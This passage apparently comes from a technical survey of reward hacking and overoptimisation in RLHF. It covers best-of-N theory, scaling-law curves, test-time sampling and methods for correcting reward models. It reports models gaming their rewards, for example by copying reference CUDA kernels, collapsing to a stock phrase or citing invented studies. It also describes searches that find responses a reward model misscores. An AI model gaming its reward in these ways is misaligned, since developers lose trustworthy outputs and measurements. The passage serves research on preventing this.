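*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the company DeepSeek, defines the advantage in GRPO as a response's reward minus the average reward of its group, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in a group of 16 gets a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, its advantage is 3.9. If half the group gets 1, each of those responses has an advantage of only 1. The division also removes the scale of the rewards, so a single response with a reward of 0.1 gets the same advantage of 3.9 if the rest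 get 0.

This can make a rare hack common. *Kevin* (2025) describes training language models to write CUDA kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. A 7-billion-parameter model often copied the reference implementation instead of writing a new one. When the model sampled no correct kernel of its own, the copies were probably the only responses with a positive reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately. The developers switched to a 32-billion-parameter model that was more likely to produce real solutions. The larger model still cheated on some tasks by optimising only the simple operations, until the developers gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's ready-made functions.

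The same mechanism could explain the run that collapsed to "Thought Process:". On a question the policy couldn't answer, the accepted phrase may have been the only response that earned a reward. The phrase works for every question, so the policy could then have used it on questions it was able to answer. This is an inference, and the kernel experiments computed reward by running code, not with a learned scorer.

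### Best-of-N as an energy-based model

Best-of-N returns response y if one of the N samples is y and the other N − 1 score lower. When individual responses are rare and no two have the same reward, the probability of this is

π_N(y|x) = N π_ref(y|x) F(r(x, y))^(N−1)

where F(r) is the share of the reference policy's responses that score r or less. Since F^(N−1) equals exp((N−1) log F), this is the formula for π* with log F(r) as the reward and β = 1/(N−1). Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, derive this identity, along with a correction for repeated responses.

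The same formula gives the divergence from the reference policy. F is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy and has density N F^(N−1) after selection, so the average of log F after selection is −1/N. The KL divergence is therefore log N − (N−1)/N, the bound Dai and Du cite. Repeated responses make the divergence smaller.

Best-of-N is therefore an energy-based model whose energy depends only on ranking. On this scale, a response at the 1st percentile has a reward of −4.6, one at the median −0.69, and one at the 99th percentile −0.01, so selection mostly avoids bad responses and hardly distinguishes between very good ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method more robust to reward hacking. It does remove the danger from extreme scores, because no response can become more than N times as likely. But it can't correct a wrong ranking. In Gans's three-response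 example, best-of-35 picked the bad response half the time.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) compares best-of-N with the ordinary KL-regularised optimum. The per-token divergence between the two goes to zero as responses get longer, provided N grows exponentially with length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response would need about 22,000 samples.

Training can get past this limit by repeating small selections. Sessa and colleagues train a policy to imitate its own best-of-2 distribution, then repeat the process from the new policy. Ten exact rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024, and 20 rounds to best-of-1,048,576. Suppose the reference policy produces the highest-scoring response one time in a million. Best-of-16 would return it about once in 62,500 attempts, but after 20 exact rounds the policy would produce it 65% of the time. A real round draws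 too few samples to find such a rare response reliably, and would probably miss it unless imitating similar responses had made it more likely.

### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of how quality changes during optimisation. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these. They then optimised against each proxy with best-of-N and with PPO.

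They wrote the gold score R as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy:

best-of-N: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The best-of-N curve peaks, then returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and returns to zero at about 7.4 times its peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000, or 10 nats. A developer who had tested only a small N would have seen quality rising and needed the fitted curve to predict the later fall.

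Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation. This suggests that the trained policies were not close to π* for any β, because π* by definition has the highest average reward possible at its KL divergence and so can't be less efficient than best-of-N. Gao and colleagues conclude instead that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation across methods. At equal proxy scores, the methods' gold scores were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

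In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty gave no measurable improvement in the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made the run converge earlier, so it acted much like early stopping. In Tan and Hong's idealised training, stopping early is exactly equivalent to a stronger penalty. The real runs didn't fully match this equivalence, because penalised policies reached a higher proxy score at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also warn that their result may depend heavily on their training settings.

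One result suggests that a stronger optimiser does not always find more errors. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started from a higher score. But both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

### How much optimisation the data can support

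In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. To measure the effect of the amount of preference data, they trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N.

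This peak rose with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data raised it less than the last. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, but a formula proportional to the number of comparisons explained only 57.1%.

Their theoretical model gives a limit on the true gain:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

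Here K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true quality, and p is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the second term is 8.7 nats. Moving the policy beyond 8.7 nats can't raise the limit on true quality, though it may still raise the proxy score.

The theory assumes that the true quality of each response is independent of every other, so comparisons give no information about responses they don't include. Real reward models do generalise to such responses. The limit also describes the best possible use of the data, not the errors a particular network makes. The theory still resembles the hypothesis about spurious regions, because in both, what the comparisons leave out determines how far a policy can safely be optimised.

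### Curves with more than one turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as selection becomes stronger under best-of-N and several related methods. Quality can therefore rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

That claim is too broad. Suppose a response is good if its proxy score is between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. Best-of-N then returns a good response 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 6% with 35 and 63% with 1,000. The theorem should hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. A test over a limited range of N may miss a later collapse or recovery.

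In a controlled test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy reward wrong only for the highest-scoring ones. They compared best-of-N, which always picks the sample with the highest proxy reward r, with soft best-of-N, which picks each sample with probability proportional to exp(λr). Even when the error affected only the top 5% of responses, best-of-N did noticeably worse than soft best-of-N once N reached about 50. With the best λ, soft best-of-N had an expected true reward about 10% higher.

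They also trained small proxies on labels from a larger reward model and scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When quality rose and then fell, choosing the right N or λ avoided the decline. To find that setting, a developer needs some true scores or another way to check the results, and the setting applies only to the selection method they tuned.

### Sampling the target at test time

Increasing N in best-of-N changes the distribution it samples from. MCMC can instead keep β fixed and use more computation to approximate the same π* more closely. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) introduces one such method, QAlign, which doesn't change the language model's weights.

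QAlign starts with an ordinary response. At each step it chooses a random position, keeps the text before it and has the language model write a new ending. It accepts the new response with probability

min{1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β) · L_old/L_new}

where L is the length in tokens. Because the new ending comes from the reference policy, the reference probabilities cancel. At β = 0.5, a revision of equal length that scores 1 point lower has a 13.5% chance of acceptance. After many steps, the method takes the most common answer among the chain's samples.

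On school mathematics problems, best-of-N improved at first and did better than QAlign for a while, but then its error rate rose while QAlign's kept falling. With a general-purpose reward model, best-of-N started to get worse at a smaller budget. The table gives accuracy after 1,024 samples from the language model Tülu 3 8B.

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
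| Best-of-N | 31.6% | 74.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 59.3% |
| Majority vote, no reward model | 49.4% | 86.3% | 43.7% | 59.4% | 72.6% |
| Vote weighted by exp(r/β) | 53.0% | 85.2% | 46.1% | 62.2% | 49.5% |
| QAlign | 58.0% | 87.8% | 51.5% | 62.5% | 75.4% |

Much of QAlign's lead over best-of-N comes from voting. A plain majority vote, which ignores the reward model, beat best-of-N by 8.8 points on average, and QAlign added another 4.8. Still, QAlign's answers improved steadily with more computation even though the reward model was imperfect, which counts against a simple version of the prediction.

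Faria and Smith explain the difference by calculating which β best-of-N corresponds to in ordinary reward units. If rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their approximation gives β = 0.62 for 16 samples and 0.32 for 1,024. A larger N therefore acts like a weaker KL penalty, whereas a longer QAlign chain leaves the penalty unchanged. (The earlier β of 1/(N−1) falls faster because it applies to the log-quantile.)

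QAlign may also have avoided spurious regions because its search was limited. It draws its revisions from the reference policy, so in 1,024 steps it would almost never propose the kind of gibberish that Zhang, Huo and colleagues found. Faria and Smith also chose β so that the chain accepted about half its proposals, which keeps the target distribution fairly close to the reference policy. Their results show that this target was good where the chain went, but they don't rule out a spurious region farther away.

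Sequential Monte Carlo moves many weighted candidates toward a target distribution at once, updating their weights along the way. When a few candidates hold most of the weight, the sampler copies those and drops the others. *Efficient Stochastic Optimisation via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Cuin, Carbone and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to train energy-based models against a reward. It carries the candidates over from one parameter update to the next instead of running a new chain each time.

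Their method is for continuous variables. A version for text could extend many unfinished responses in parallel and copy the most promising ones, but it would have to estimate ψ, the average of exp(r/β) over possible completions. A sampler that used the reward of the unfinished text instead could miss some failures. For example, it would probably drop the gibberish from the first scrambling method early, because that gibberish got its high scores only near the end.

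### Sudden onset

A policy can improve for a long time and then quickly get worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied nine flawed reward functions in simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They trained policies of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

In five of the nine cases, true performance fell as the proxy reward rose, and four of those falls were sudden. In one of them, the reward was the average speed of cars on a highway, and the true aim was to minimise commuting time. Smaller policies merged their cars into the traffic, slowing it slightly. Above a certain size, policies stopped their cars on the ramp, which kept the highway fast but left those passengers stuck.

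Pan and colleagues wrote these reward functions by hand, so the flaw didn't come from missing preference data. It was there for every policy, but only the larger ones found a way to exploit it. As with samplers, testing a reward with a weak optimiser can miss a serious error. The other four reward functions didn't reduce true performance. In the Atari game, for example, larger policies rewarded for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible also scored more points, although some exploited a bug that kept the plane still.

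Reward hacking can also seem to start suddenly within a single run, even if the pressure on the policy is constant. In Tan and Hong's idealised training without a KL penalty, the log odds of a bad response rise at a steady rate equal to its reward lead. A response that starts at a probability of one in 10,000 takes as long to reach 1% as to go from 1% to 50%. A developer who reads 100 responses at each checkpoint would probably notice little for the first half of that time. Ordinary policy-gradient training can be more abrupt, because a rare response seldom contributes to the updates.

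### Evidence from recent training runs

An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek's developers encountered reward hacking when they trained against their reward model for helpfulness. They found that a reward assigned by a model becomes easier to exploit as training progresses. They trained the model on mathematics and code mainly with rules that check the answer, and limited reinforcement learning to hundreds of steps for tasks without a reliable signal, such as writing.

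The final stage of training, which included general-purpose tasks, still raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1% to 87.6%. A reward model can therefore be useful in a short run even if it fails in a longer one. But the result doesn't show how the reward model would perform beyond the length of that run, and another language model judged the benchmark responses.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares related models on tasks that they can complete honestly or by exploiting a flaw. DeepSeek-V3, post-trained mostly on example answers, exploited flaws 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained from the same base model with reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The two differ in their whole post-training process, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The benchmark also measures how often models exploit flaws in tasks, rather than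 flaws in a learned reward model.

Longer training doesn't always lead to hacking. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), which trains models with automatically checked rewards, some models learned to cheat while others did not. Cheating was also less common on harder programming problems, which suggests that exploiting a flaw can require skill.

The evidence supports a narrower prediction than the one taken from short-run samplers. More optimisation can expose errors when it weakens the effective penalty or lets the policy reach new responses, but more computation on a fixed target doesn't necessarily expose them. A rise and fall in quality also doesn't show that a run stopped short of convergence, because Gans's three-response example produces the same curve with an exact optimum at every β.

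### Reweighting reference samples

A developer can test whether a bad result comes from the target or from the approximation. The test has four steps:

1. Draw many responses from the reference policy and score them with the reward model.
2. Give each response a weight proportional to exp(r/β), using the β from training.
3. Measure true quality with human ratings or a stronger reward model, and take the weighted average. This estimates the quality of π*.
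4. Measure the trained policy's quality in the same way and compare the two.

If the reweighted samples are also bad, the problem is the target, and a better optimiser wouldn't help. If they are good but the policy's are bad, training has failed to approximate the target. This comparison distinguishes the two kinds of failure that Korbak and colleagues described.

Aouad and colleagues ran the first half of this test. They reweighted their 8,192 responses per prompt and measured the gold score at different values of β. As the amount of data increased, the best scores followed almost the same curve as best-of-N. They didn't train a policy to compare with these results, leaving that to future work.

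Faria and Smith's results include a looser comparison with a trained policy. Their weighted vote uses the same weights and averaged 59.2% on the five benchmarks. A DPO policy trained from the same starting model did better, averaging 65.6% with a plain majority vote, but DPO has its own implicit reward and penalty strength, so the two methods didn't have the same target.

The weights become unreliable when π* is far from the reference policy. The effective sample size, 1/Σw² for weights that add up to one, estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the effective sample size is about exp(−σ²/β²) times the number of samples drawn. The table gives the result for 8,192 samples.

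| β, in units of σ | KL divergence of π* (nats) | Effective samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3,014 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 150 |
| 0.4 | 3.1 | 16 |
| 0.33 | 4.5 | 1 |

Beyond a divergence of about 4 nats, one or two responses determine the estimate. No weighting of 8,192 samples can represent a divergence of more than log 8,192, or about 9 nats.

A region missing from the samples is more dangerous because the effective sample size doesn't reveal it. Suppose a bad region has a reference probability of one in a million and a reward 20β higher than that of other responses. It would hold 99.8% of the target's probability, but 8,192 samples would miss it 99.2% of the time. The weights and the reweighted responses would then both look good. If the trained policy later found the region, the test would wrongly attribute a fault in the target to the training.

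The formula for π* suggests another check that avoids this problem. For an exact optimum,

r(x, y)/β − log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = log Z(x)

for every response to the same prompt. A developer can compute the left side for the trained policy's own responses and see whether it is roughly constant. If it is much lower for the hacked responses, training has made them more common than their reward justifies. If it is about the same for good and hacked responses, the policy is following the target in that respect, and the reward model or the penalty needs to change.

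Under the starting values assumed earlier for the run that collapsed to "Thought Process:", the phrase became about 9,400 times as likely while correct answers became rarer. If both earned the same reward, the left side would have been much lower for the phrase, which would suggest that training rather than the target had made it dominant. The check needs only probabilities and rewards that the developer can already compute, but it can't detect high-reward responses that the policy has never written.

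## Training methods that lower reward on the policy's own outputs

If the target distribution favours bad responses, a better optimiser only produces them more reliably, so developers have to change the reward model. Maximum-likelihood training of an EBM corrects such errors by raising the energy of the model's own samples. The equivalent for a reward model is to lower the reward of responses that the optimal policy writes too often. Several methods come close to this, although the comparison with EBM training is mostly an inference. They differ in where they get the responses whose reward they lower and in how they determine that a response is bad.

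| Method | Source of the lowered responses | What decides that they are bad | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rounds of comparisons | The current policy | Annotators | Labelling |
| Self-labelled updates | The current policy | The reward model's own scores | Small |
| Adversarial search | A policy or decoder built to fool the reward model | An assumption built into the search | Running the search |
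| Log-partition penalty | The target distribution | Nothing | Sampling from the target |
| Ensemble | The current policy | Disagreement between reward models | Several reward models |

### New comparisons from the current policy

Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes. They train a policy, ask annotators to compare its responses, retrain the reward model on the old and new comparisons, and train the policy again. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did this in 2022, updating their reward models and policies about once a week.

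In the earlier example with answers A to D, reward 2 gave 5 points to D, the answer that cites an invented study. The reference policy writes D only 1% of the time, so 1,000 random pairs of its responses include about 20 that compare D with another answer. The policy that is optimal under reward 2 writes D 32% of the time, so 1,000 pairs of its responses include about 437 such comparisons. Because reinforcement learning makes the error appear this often, annotators only have to recognise it and don't have to search for it. Annotators who noticed that the study was invented would prefer A and B in most of these comparisons, and retraining would bring D's score down to about C's.

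Each round of comparisons covers only what the current policy writes. Once D's score has fallen, the next policy rarely writes D, so the score could drift back up unless developers keep the old comparisons. If annotators can't tell that the study is invented, the new comparisons may reinforce the error. In the clinical counselling and creative writing experiments mentioned earlier, retraining on discovered hacks did not prevent reward hacking.

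### Updates without new labels

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents R2M, a method that updates the reward model at every training step without new annotations. R2M gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy computes for each token. An added attention layer combines these with the reward model's own representation of the response. The large language model inside the reward model stays frozen, so each update changes only the added layer and the final scoring layer.

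For each prompt, the policy writes several responses (eight in the dialogue experiments). R2M treats the highest-scoring response as chosen and the lowest-scoring as rejected, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to this pair. A second loss term widens the score gaps between the responses, because their scores tend to become nearly identical late in training.

R2M raises the reward of whichever response already scores highest, but if the hypothesis about spurious regions is right, training should do the reverse. Huang and colleagues illustrate reward hacking with a reward model that had learned to favour responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this pattern until training collapsed. If R2M's group of responses included one of these apologies, it would probably have the top score, and the Bradley–Terry update would raise it further.

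Even so, the method improved the trained policies. The table shows results with RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The dialogue columns give length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the last column gives the win rate of summaries against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen2.5 3B | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
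|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 15.5% | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 21.9% | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated on its own labels | 23.2% | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 24.8% | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Updating the scoring layer on its own labels helped in dialogue but hurt in summarisation, so most of R2M's advantage seems to come from the hidden states. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered the Llama policy's win rate to 25.4%. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out human comparisons from 72.3% to 77.4% with the Qwen policy and 78.6% with the Llama policy.

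The hidden states may help because they differ between hacked and normal responses. Huang and colleagues sorted responses into these two groups by hand and measured how similar their hidden states were. The average similarity was 0.67 among hacked responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. A reward model with access to the hidden states could learn to use this difference to score hacked responses lower, although R2M does not label which responses are hacked.

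The policies trained with R2M moved further from the reference policy than those trained with a fixed reward model, but still got higher win rates. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that R2M resists overoptimisation. They also prove that R2M has a smaller upper bound on its reward error, but a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error. The win rates were measured at the end of runs of a set length, so they don't show whether quality would have fallen with longer training.

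### Searching for misscored responses

Adversarial training looks for errors in the reward model before the main policy can exploit them. In 2025, Bukharin and colleagues introduced Adv-RM, which uses reinforcement learning to train a separate policy to write responses that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores low. Developers then add these responses to the preference data as rejected examples, paired with ordinary responses. The second reward model replaces an annotator, so the search can't find errors that the two models share. Bukharin and colleagues report that reinforcement learning was more stable with the retrained reward model.

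Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, use a cheaper search called REFORM, which needs neither a second reward model nor a reinforcement learning run. To find bad responses with high scores, they start with a policy trained on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write responses people would reject. At each token, they take the policy's most likely candidates and choose the one that maximises

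r(x, text so far) + α log π_bad(token | x, earlier text)

where "text so far" includes the candidate token. The first term looks for a high reward, and the second keeps the text fluent. They also run the search in the other direction, guiding a well-trained policy towards good responses with low scores. It therefore addresses Type II errors, in which the reward model undervalues a good response, as well as spurious high rewards.

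The search can be interpreted in energy-based terms, although Pathmanathan and Huang don't do so. Maximising r + α log π_bad over whole responses is the same as finding the most probable response under π_bad · exp(r/α), which is the target distribution with the bad policy as the reference and α in place of β. REFORM approximates this one token at a time by scoring unfinished text, so it could miss errors that appear only near the end of a response, as in one of the gibberish attacks. It also considers only likely tokens, which keeps it close to normal language.

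Pathmanathan and Huang applied the search to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently, because earlier work had found these pairs especially influential. They kept a bad variant only if it scored higher than the original chosen response, and a good variant only if it scored lower than the original rejected one. They then retrained the reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

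The experiments used 7-billion-parameter Mistral models and two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless comparisons and BeaverTails. After retraining, accuracy on ordinary test pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on the first dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the second, or by about 3 and 9 pairs out of 512. But the retrained models generally lost less accuracy than the original models when another language model made responses wordier, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words. They did slightly worse than the original models when it capitalized harmful words.

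On BeaverTails, the researchers also used the new reward model for best-of-16 selection, PPO and DPO. With all three methods, the responses were about as fluent as with the original reward model, and Gemini rated them as equally or slightly less harmful. The PPO run used early stopping, so it is weak evidence of how the reward model would perform under long optimisation. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim general robustness, since no search over text can generate every possible failure.

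REFORM can label a good answer as bad, because a policy trained on reversed preferences can still write one by accident. The reward model would then learn to reject it. The gibberish search of Zhang, Huo and colleagues avoids this problem by scrambling every response before scoring it, which guarantees that the result is bad. It could supply any number of correctly labelled negatives, but training on them would correct the reward model in remote regions that a KL-regularised policy would rarely reach.

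### A penalty on the log partition function

A penalty can lower the reward of the optimal policy's responses without any search or labels. Dai and Du describe value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), which adds the expected log partition function to the reward model's loss. In its pessimistic form, the loss for a prompt is

L = Bradley–Terry loss + α β log Z(x)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, so its gradient is

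∇(β log Z(x)) = Σ π*(y|x) ∇r(x, y)

Each training step moves against this gradient, so it lowers the reward of every response in proportion to the response's probability under the target distribution. Maximum likelihood training treats an EBM's samples the same way.

In the example with answers A to D, the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for both reward functions, but the penalty differs. At β = 1, log Z is 1.14 under reward 1 and 1.53 under reward 2, so the combined loss is lower for reward 1, which gives the invented study no bonus. The penalty pushes D's score down in proportion to how often the optimal policy writes D, so the push is strongest when the error does the most harm. With the other scores fixed, that policy writes D 32% of the time when D's score is 5, 6% when it is 3 and 0.3% when it is 0.

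The penalty needs an anchor, because the Bradley–Terry loss ignores constants. Without one, training could reduce log Z forever by subtracting a constant from every score. One solution is to subtract the reward of the chosen response from the penalty. The formula for π* then gives

β log Z(x) − r(x, y⁺) = −β log[π*(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)]

The gradient of this expression contains both terms of the EBM gradient, with the chosen responses as the data. The anchored penalty therefore adds maximum-likelihood training of the target distribution on the chosen responses to the usual training on preference comparisons. If the policy acts as its own reward model, as in DPO, the penalty becomes ordinary supervised training on the chosen responses.

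Reversing the sign of the penalty makes the method optimistic. Training then raises the reward of responses that the optimal policy favours, which encourages the policy to explore them. Dai and Du explain that optimism suits online training, where new labels will arrive, and pessimism suits offline training on a fixed dataset.

The main difficulty is estimating an average over the target distribution. Reweighting samples from the reference policy works only when the target is close to that policy, so for a more distant target the natural alternative is to sample from the trained policy.

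### The link with adversarial networks and inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning has long used the policy's own outputs as negative samples. It looks for a reward that would explain an expert's demonstrations. Dai and Du show that in the maximum-entropy version, the gradient raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of behaviour sampled from the optimal policy for the current reward. Exact training would require solving a new reinforcement learning problem at every step. Guided cost learning avoids this by improving one policy alongside the reward and reweighting its samples.

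In 2016, Finn and colleagues showed that guided cost learning is also a generative adversarial network. Such a network trains a generator to produce convincing outputs and a discriminator to tell them from real data. Dai and Du give the discriminator's form as

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), with p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

where q is the sampler's distribution. Its log odds are −E(x) − log Z − log q(x). These are the log odds of noise-contrastive estimation with one noise sample per data point, except that the noise now comes from a sampler that learns to imitate the model.

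Keeping the sampler's probability q separate lets developers reuse the reward model. In generative adversarial imitation learning, a related method with an ordinary discriminator, once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator outputs 50% for everything and no longer contains the expert's reward. With Finn and colleagues' form, the discriminator also outputs 50% at that point, but its energy still describes the data. The form requires the exact probability of each sample, which is hard to get from most image generators, but a language model can compute it for any response, so the approach should be practical for text.

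BBox-Adapter, which Dai and Du also describe, already trains an energy on text in a similar way. It adapts a language model that developers can access only through an interface that returns text. A small second model learns to assign an energy to each response, using good responses as positives and the original model's responses as negatives. Later rounds can add the adapted system's own earlier outputs as negatives. The original model's probabilities cancel out of the loss, so training does not require them.

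All these methods need examples of what the policy should produce. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrations are close to optimal, so any difference between the policy's outputs and the demonstrations counts as a mistake. But RLHF usually aims to produce better responses than those in the comparisons.

### Conservative methods for fixed datasets

Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem as a fixed set of comparisons. It trains a policy from recorded experience, and the policy can exploit actions that nobody tried and that the learned value function, Q, overestimates. Conservative Q-learning, which Aviral Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for fitting Q. In its best-known form, the penalty for a state s is

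α (log Σ exp Q(s, a) − average of Q(s, a) over recorded actions)

where the sum runs over all actions a. The gradient of the first term is an average over a policy that chooses actions in proportion to exp(Q). Training therefore lowers the value of actions that this policy would choose and raises the value of recorded ones. With a reference policy and β added, it is the anchored log-partition penalty.

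Aviral Kumar and colleagues proved that, if α is large enough, the learned value of a policy does not exceed its true value, apart from sampling error. The proof doesn't apply directly to reward models, because comparisons give no absolute values to check against.

Conservative objective models, which Trabucco and colleagues proposed in 2021, apply the idea to design problems, such as finding a molecule or a robot shape with a high predicted score. They generate negative samples by taking a fixed number of gradient steps from designs in the dataset towards higher scores. Training lowers the scores of these samples and raises those of the real designs. This resembles contrastive divergence and, like it, can miss spurious regions far from the data.

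The weakness matters less if developers later search for the best design in the same way as during training. A search that starts from the data and takes the same number of steps stays roughly where training has corrected the scores. The model then depends on its optimiser, much like an energy learned with a short-run sampler. This dependence is useful as long as nobody changes the optimiser. In RLHF, developers would correct the reward model using the same policy, penalty and training length that they plan to use in the final run.

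### A policy that lags or circles

When the policy is the sampler, the penalty depends on how well the policy follows a changing reward. The earlier identity J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*) implies that J(π) is at most β log Z(x), so developers who put J(π) in the reward model's loss minimise only a lower bound on the intended penalty. Dai and Du point out the same difficulty for EBMs, where training can make the bound smaller without improving the likelihood if the sampler doesn't keep up with changes in the energy.

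In *Exploring bidirectional bounds for minimax-training of Energy-based models*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found on toy data that the energy of the training examples kept falling towards minus infinity instead of settling. In a separate test, they fixed the energy at its correct value and trained only the sampler. It still collapsed onto part of the distribution, so a sampler can leave regions unchecked even when its target doesn't change.

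Geng and colleagues train the sampler on the lower bound and the energy on an upper bound. The upper bound adds an estimate of how far the sampler is from the model, so training can't improve the energy's objective just by moving the model away from the sampler. One version penalises differences between the slope of the energy and the slope of the sampler's log probability. They report that this made training stable. Because both slopes are taken with respect to the output, the penalty would need a different form for text.

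An imperfect sampler can still be better than short chains. Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *No MCMC for Me*, compared several EBM training methods on handwritten digits, using a network whose exact likelihood they could compute. Direct maximum likelihood gave an average log-likelihood of −791 on test images (higher is better), compared with −1,138 for training with a learned sampler and −4,207 for training with persistent chains. The chains' samples looked like digits, but exact samples from the same model did not.

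Grathwohl and colleagues' learned sampler reproduced 999 of 1,000 digit combinations in a smaller version of Kumar, Ozair and colleagues' stacked-digit test, which measures only missing modes. Grathwohl and colleagues acknowledge that the sampler never fully matches the energy model's distribution during training.

The policy and the reward model can also oscillate. Suppose the reward model has a single weight, w, which adds w points to long answers and subtracts w from short ones, although length doesn't affect quality. If w is positive, the policy shifts towards long answers, and training the reward model to lower the reward on those answers reduces w. When w reaches zero, the policy is still producing mostly long answers, so w keeps falling and becomes negative. The policy then shifts towards short answers, and the process reverses. With small updates and no KL penalty, the oscillations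 continue indefinitely.

A KL penalty shrinks the swings between long and short answers if the reference policy writes both equally often, because the penalty pulls the policy back to an even mix. Keeping negatives from earlier rounds also helps, since the reward model then has to score long and short answers correctly at the same time. Several newer reward models over-corrected and ended up favouring short answers, which looks like half of such a cycle.

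### Ensembles and the Energy-Based Reward Model

Developers can train an ensemble of reward models and give the policy either the lowest score for each response or the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models. This lowers the reward of suspicious responses without changing any of the reward models. Huang and colleagues classify these methods as uncertainty-based corrections.

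Suppose five reward models give a hacked answer scores of 6, 5, 3, 1 and 0, and give a good answer scores between 1.8 and 2.2. The hacked answer has the higher average, 3 compared with about 2, but its lowest score is 0 and the good answer's is 1.8, so using the lowest score favours the good answer. If all five models gave the hacked answer a score of 5, the ensemble would favour it whether developers used the average or the lowest score.

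*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* reports that both rules nearly eliminated overoptimisation with best-of-N in its synthetic set-up. With PPO, the rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because reward models trained on the same data share some errors. Reward models with different pretraining gave better protection than those that differed only in fine-tuning, consistent with the larger disagreements between them. The compute required grows with the number of reward models that score each response.

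The Energy-Based Reward Model, which Lochab and Zhang proposed in 2025, is less closely related to the hypothesis than its name suggests. It adds a small network to an existing reward model and assigns an energy to each possible reward value for a given response, with lower energy for more plausible values. To score a response, the method starts from the original reward and adjusts it towards a more plausible value.

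The partition function in Lochab and Zhang's method sums over possible reward values for one response, whereas the partition function of π* sums over all possible responses to one prompt. Training therefore contrasts a response's likely reward with unlikely rewards, and never contrasts good responses with those the policy overproduces. This can make noisy scores more reliable, and Lochab and Zhang report that it delayed reward hacking. But if the network confidently assigns a high reward to an unfamiliar bad response, the method doesn't search for that response or lower its score.

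### Good answers that nobody has rated

The main objection to lowering rewards without labels is that the policy may have found a good answer. In the example with answers A to D, the log-partition penalty lowers D's reward because the optimal policy writes D often and the comparisons don't offset the penalty. It would lower D's reward by the same amount if D cited a real and decisive study. Hopfield's unlearning had the same limitation.

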